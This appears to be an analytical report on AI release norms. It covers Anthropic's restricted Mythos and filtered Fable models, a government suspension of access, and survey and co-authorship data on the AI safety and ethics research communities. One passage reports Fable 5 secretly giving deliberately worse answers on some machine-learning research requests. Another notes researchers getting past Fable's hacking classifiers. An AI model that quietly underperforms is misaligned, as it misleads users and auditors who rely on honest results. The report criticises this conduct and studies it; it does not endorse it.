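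Anthropic's reasoning resembles OpenAI's in 2019, but the evidence is much better. Anthropic could point to specific flaws that software makers had since fixed, while OpenAI had only imagined how people might misuse GPT-2. Simon Willison, a developer unaffiliated with Anthropic, supported the precaution in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

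Anthropic could not easily have left out the dangerous skill. MeriTalk quotes the company as saying that it had not trained Mythos specifically for this skill, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements make a model better at both repairing and attacking software.

Critics objected to the position this gave Anthropic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful ways to break into almost every well-known software project. The article adds that the release concentrated risk as well as power, because thieves had more reason to steal the model's parameters. Large technology companies were also prominent among the first to benefit, while small businesses had to wait for others to fix the software they used.

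Outsiders learned more about Mythos than they usually do about a withheld model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on it, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public. But outsiders could not run the tests themselves.

### One model with two levels of access

Two months later, Anthropic began selling a model of this kind widely. On June 9 it released the first Fable and Mythos pair, with Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Fable had classifiers that blocked requests about hacking, including many harmless ones. OpenAI's public and restricted versions of GPT-2 had differed in parameter count in 2019, but Fable and Mythos had identical parameters and differed in their filters and in who could use them.

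The arrangement lasted three days. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear and fair legal process.

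Its tests found that much weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, identified the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration of an attack. The government could make Anthropic withdraw its model in an evening because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. The government had no such power over copies of a Chinese model on people's own computers.

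On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, while the safer Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said the model was below its own risk threshold and that this kind of approval should not become permanent. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing companies one by one without law, process or oversight.

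Her criticism also applies, in part, to releases that a company controls. An organization that gets early access can protect itself sooner and may gain an advantage over its competitors, whoever grants the access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make either arrangement fairer.

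Hosted access also lets a developer change a model without users knowing. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to some requests about machine-learning research, without telling users. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the model to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user when it did. The original design would have misled anyone testing Fable's abilities in that field, because they could not have known whether a poor result came from the model or the hidden restriction. Outside auditors of a hosted model therefore depend on the developer to be honest about what it is serving.

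Anthropic has kept the two levels and made the restricted one easier to join. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Life scientists can apply through a separate program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. An ethics researcher can test Fable for bias like any other customer, but neither special program is meant for that work or provides the training data.

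## Whether the split explains the different norms

Ethics researchers have mostly built norms for documentation and advice, while existential-safety researchers have mostly built norms that control who can use a model and when a company may release it. The simplest explanation is that the two communities fear different harms, but people's jobs and companies' profits could have produced much the same result.

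### Three explanations and what each predicts

- **Beliefs about harm:** People design norms against the harms they fear. If so, they should favor the same norms wherever they work, and a change of mind should change what they do.
- **Position:** People use whatever controls they have. A conference committee can question or reject a paper, while a company can keep a model on its own servers. If so, ethics researchers who control a model should restrict its use, and existential-safety researchers without one should turn to papers, audits and petitions.
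- **Commercial interest:** Companies keep the norms that suit them. If so, the norms that would cost a company most should be the weakest there, whichever community proposed them.

All three explanations could be partly right, and they often predict the same thing. The most useful cases for telling them apart are those where one factor changes and the others stay the same, as when a company treats two proposals from the same researchers differently.

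### How separate the communities are

The belief explanation works only if the two communities are distinct enough to have their own norms. Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by studying who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a trial on 225 papers with known topics, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also returned many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

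A paper that matched only safety keywords was labeled safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was labeled ethics, and one that matched both was labeled mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. Random pairing would have kept only about half of them there, so the separation is real. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. (The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide lowers each community's rate but counts only once in the total.)

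These three percentages are exactly consistent if every author in the calculation belonged to one side or the other. But 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed. The calculation apparently left them out or assigned each to a side, so the 83.1% figure is weak evidence of how people who work in both fields collaborate.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. This result is often quoted as about 5% of papers supplying over 85% of the links between the communities, but the detailed results give the figure for authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share fell only from 88.1% to 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so this concentration is only weak evidence of a split between safety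 and ethics.

Distance between researchers is a better measure. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are far from one another as well as from safety researchers.

The labels are also broader than the two communities. The safety terms include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "testing", so someone in the safety group may not be particularly worried about extinction. The study left out preprints and blog posts, where existential-safety researchers publish much of their work.

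### How rarely papers engage with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with that of 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers, this time including preprints. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the paper engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low.

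| Engagement | Combination | Category | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Low | High | Coexistence | 72 |
| High | High | Bridging | 59 |
| High | Low | Confrontation | 32 |

A paper that cites the other field without discussing its positions gets a 2 for engagement, so it can still count as disengaged. 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field at least once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions, but the scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A researcher who measures bias against a dialect, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

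The scoring required judgment. The researchers checked 272 papers, and their agreement with the model was at first only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Reading these reasons may have swayed the researchers as well as corrected their mistakes. Even so, confrontational papers were clearly rare, at about 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers, far fewer than the arguments over the pause letter might suggest.

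Neither study can show why a community adopted a norm. People write papers with others who share their department, conferences or funding. Differences in belief, position or commercial interest could all produce the same separate clusters. The data also don't record which norms an author supports. A norm can spread without collaboration, since a company can adopt model cards after reading about them.

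A better test would be to follow researchers who change employers and see whether their views on release change too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding, lobbying and institutions out of their study and acknowledge that these may be the main causes of confrontation.

### What researchers say they want

Surveys can connect beliefs to norms more directly. In 2019, 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences answered questions about AI governance. Most wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority, and most thought institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. Those who gave safety a higher priority were more likely to support such review.

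The belief explanation predicts this, but a generally cautious person might support both safety research and review without one view causing the other. The survey also measured what people favored in principle, which may differ from what they would accept for their own papers. Many researchers disliked the impact statements that NeurIPS introduced the following year.

The finding fits poorly with a clean split. Ethics researchers helped to build the norm of review before publication at NeurIPS, and in the survey, concern about safety was associated with support for that norm. But this concern need not involve extinction, so the survey can't show that existential-safety researchers in particular favored review.

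A much larger survey from 2024 allows a comparison between workplaces. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers. The researchers didn't ask about review before publication, so they could not check the 2019 result. When they asked what one thing worried people most, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 4.5% bias. Deliberate misuse was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Most respondents did not name either community's main concern as their greatest worry.

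Similar shares of university researchers (47%) and industry researchers (43%) said AI companies should train only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Across all workplaces, more than 65% wanted either permission or a way to opt out. Yet scaling labs built their models on huge scrapes of the web without asking the writers. The companies' practice doesn't seem to follow from what AI researchers in general believe, which is evidence that commercial interest explains it.

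Most respondents also thought advanced models should be open source, while the leading American labs keep theirs on their own servers. The inference is weaker here because the survey did not define "open source", and "industry" covered many companies besides the scaling labs. Staff at those labs may think differently. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey.

Views differed somewhat between workplaces. Company researchers more often thought the public worried too much about AI's risks, and almost none named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. People may come to think like their employers, or choose employers they already agree with.

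Surveys of AI researchers can also miss the ethics community. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who objected that a large survey about AI's future had not drawn on FAccT or AIES, which she called the "top AI venues" for ethics. A survey that recruits only at general machine-learning conferences can show what the average researcher thinks, but it compares the two communities poorly.

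Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 risks that covered both communities' concerns. The ratings took place over three rounds in late 2025, and participants could revise theirs after seeing other people's reasons. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power, and false information. Even with practical safeguards in place, they gave environmental harm and inequality more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

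The combined ranking doesn't match either community's agenda, but averages could hide two groups that each rated their own concerns highly, and the method encourages participants to agree. The study's finding on responsibility is easier to interpret. The experts judged developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them. A developer that sets its own rules therefore decides how much protection other people get, whichever harm it is trying to prevent.

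### The explanations against the record

Google's treatment of its Ethical AI team comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same researchers, with similar beliefs, helped develop model cards and wrote "Stochastic Parrots". Google adopted the cards but tried to dissociate itself from the paper, which, unlike the cards, threatened its plans. Commercial interest explains this difference best, although Google gave scientific reasons that outsiders can't fully assess.

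GPT-2 is better evidence that beliefs explain the different norms. OpenAI had no commercial product when it staged the release in 2019, so it was not protecting sales, though it may have welcomed the publicity. Connor Leahy, who also had no product, withheld his copy of the model after a MIRI researcher changed his mind, so a change of belief led directly to a change of practice. MIRI, a nonprofit with nothing to sell, also withheld research.

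OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to offer GPT-3 through hosted access. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. One OpenAI employee described hosted access as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Shevlane points out that a company needs control over access both to charge customers and to stop misuse. He leaves open whether preventing misuse was the purpose of the arrangement or a bonus.

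BigScience's position as the developer of a large model only partly explains how it released BLOOM. The model was as large as GPT-3, and BigScience, like OpenAI, banned particular uses, which fits the prediction that people who control a model will restrict it. But unlike OpenAI, which faced the same kind of choice, BigScience documented much of its data and let anyone download the parameters. Its members valued openness, and the group had no hosted product to protect, so belief and commercial interest are hard to separate here.

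A conference's institutional position explains why its review is so mild. NeurIPS could have rejected the GPT-3 paper, but it could not have restricted the model. Existential-safety researchers in the same role might have flagged different papers, but they would have had no more power.

All three explanations help account for the capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covers biological weapons and automated research because the people who wrote it feared catastrophe. It can stop a release because Anthropic controls its models. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause once it judged that pausing alone would mean falling behind.

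Commercial interest may also help explain why the labs' frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Few models reach a threshold for catastrophic weapons, so a company can adopt such a threshold and still sell most of what it builds. A strict threshold for bias against dialects might block nearly everything, since researchers found that bias in all ten open-weight models they tested in 2026. But nobody has published evidence that a lab considered such a threshold and rejected it because of the cost. The labs may have had other dangers in mind when they wrote the frameworks.

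Commercial interest alone does not explain some costly decisions. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market in April 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models in November. The company may have gained trust or avoided legal trouble, but it also gave up sales. It could reverse both decisions later. Commercial interest explains companies' reluctance to make binding promises better than it explains all their decisions.

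### People and practices on both sides

Several people have worked in both settings. Irene Solaiman helped plan the staged release of GPT-2 at OpenAI and later wrote about degrees of openness at Hugging Face, where she treated concentrated power and misuse as parts of one problem. The belief explanation predicts that her views stayed much the same after the move, while the position explanation predicts that they changed with her employer. Her published work fits neither prediction neatly. She defended caution at OpenAI, but her team there also studied bias, and at Hugging Face she still considered some limits on access legitimate.

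Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that present harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, has positions at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, whose first author was Yoshua Bengio, also had contributors known for criticizing scale or working on ethics. They included Emma Strubell, who led the first well-known estimate of AI's carbon footprint; Gaël Varoquaux, a critic of the belief that bigger is better; and Deborah Raji, who helped run ethics review at NeurIPS. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglected bias and fairness. If they are right, including ethics researchers was not enough to change its focus.

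Practices have also passed between the two fields. Ethics researchers at Google introduced model cards, and the scaling labs now publish similar documents, called system cards, that report on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The labs still publish test results at release but give much less space to how results differ between groups of people. In the other direction, NeurIPS ethics reviewers upheld the security researchers' rule of warning an operator before publishing an attack, and Anthropic applied a version of that rule when it gave software makers early access to Mythos.

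Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both literatures also raise concerns about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often with different aims. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people challenge decisions, while safety researchers study a model's internal activity to monitor and control it. On governance, ethics papers focus on who is liable for harm, and safety papers on whether systems are robust and hard to misuse.

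Among the papers that engaged with or combined the two fields' concerns, about three-quarters from each side discussed what safety tests can establish. This shared concern is a practical basis for cooperation, since a poor benchmark misleads people whether it measures stereotypes or deception. A joint test could check whether a safeguard against one harm makes another worse. For example, some methods of reducing toxic language also bias a model against marginalized groups, so a lab that measured only toxicity would overestimate its success.

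Researchers in the two fields don't always work together on the concerns they share. Of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields, 13 discussed the knowledge and legal authority that public oversight needs. Only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers did, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ones. Some ethics researchers are therefore asking for the same kind of oversight as safety researchers while rejecting the safety field's view of the problem.

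### How much each explanation accounts for

Differences in belief explain most of the differences in what the norms cover, such as why datasheets include questions about consent while safety frameworks cover weapons. They also explain why people with no commercial interest have sometimes withheld their work, but they explain much less about how strong a norm is. An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS and an outside evaluator at METR worry about different harms, but both can only advise.

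That difference in strength comes mainly from where each community's members work. The procedures that can stop a model exist inside the companies that own the models, or in governments with power over those companies. The existential-safety community's norms look stronger partly because more of its members work at scaling labs. Their beliefs contributed indirectly, since many of them took those jobs because they were convinced that safety research needs frontier models.

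Commercial interest best explains which norms last inside a company, most visibly when a norm would limit what the company can build. Bender and Gebru wanted developers to collect no more text than they could document, and Anthropic once promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. These proposals came from opposite sides of the split, and either could have forced a company to stop scaling. The labs kept collecting more text than anyone could document, and Anthropic withdrew its promise.
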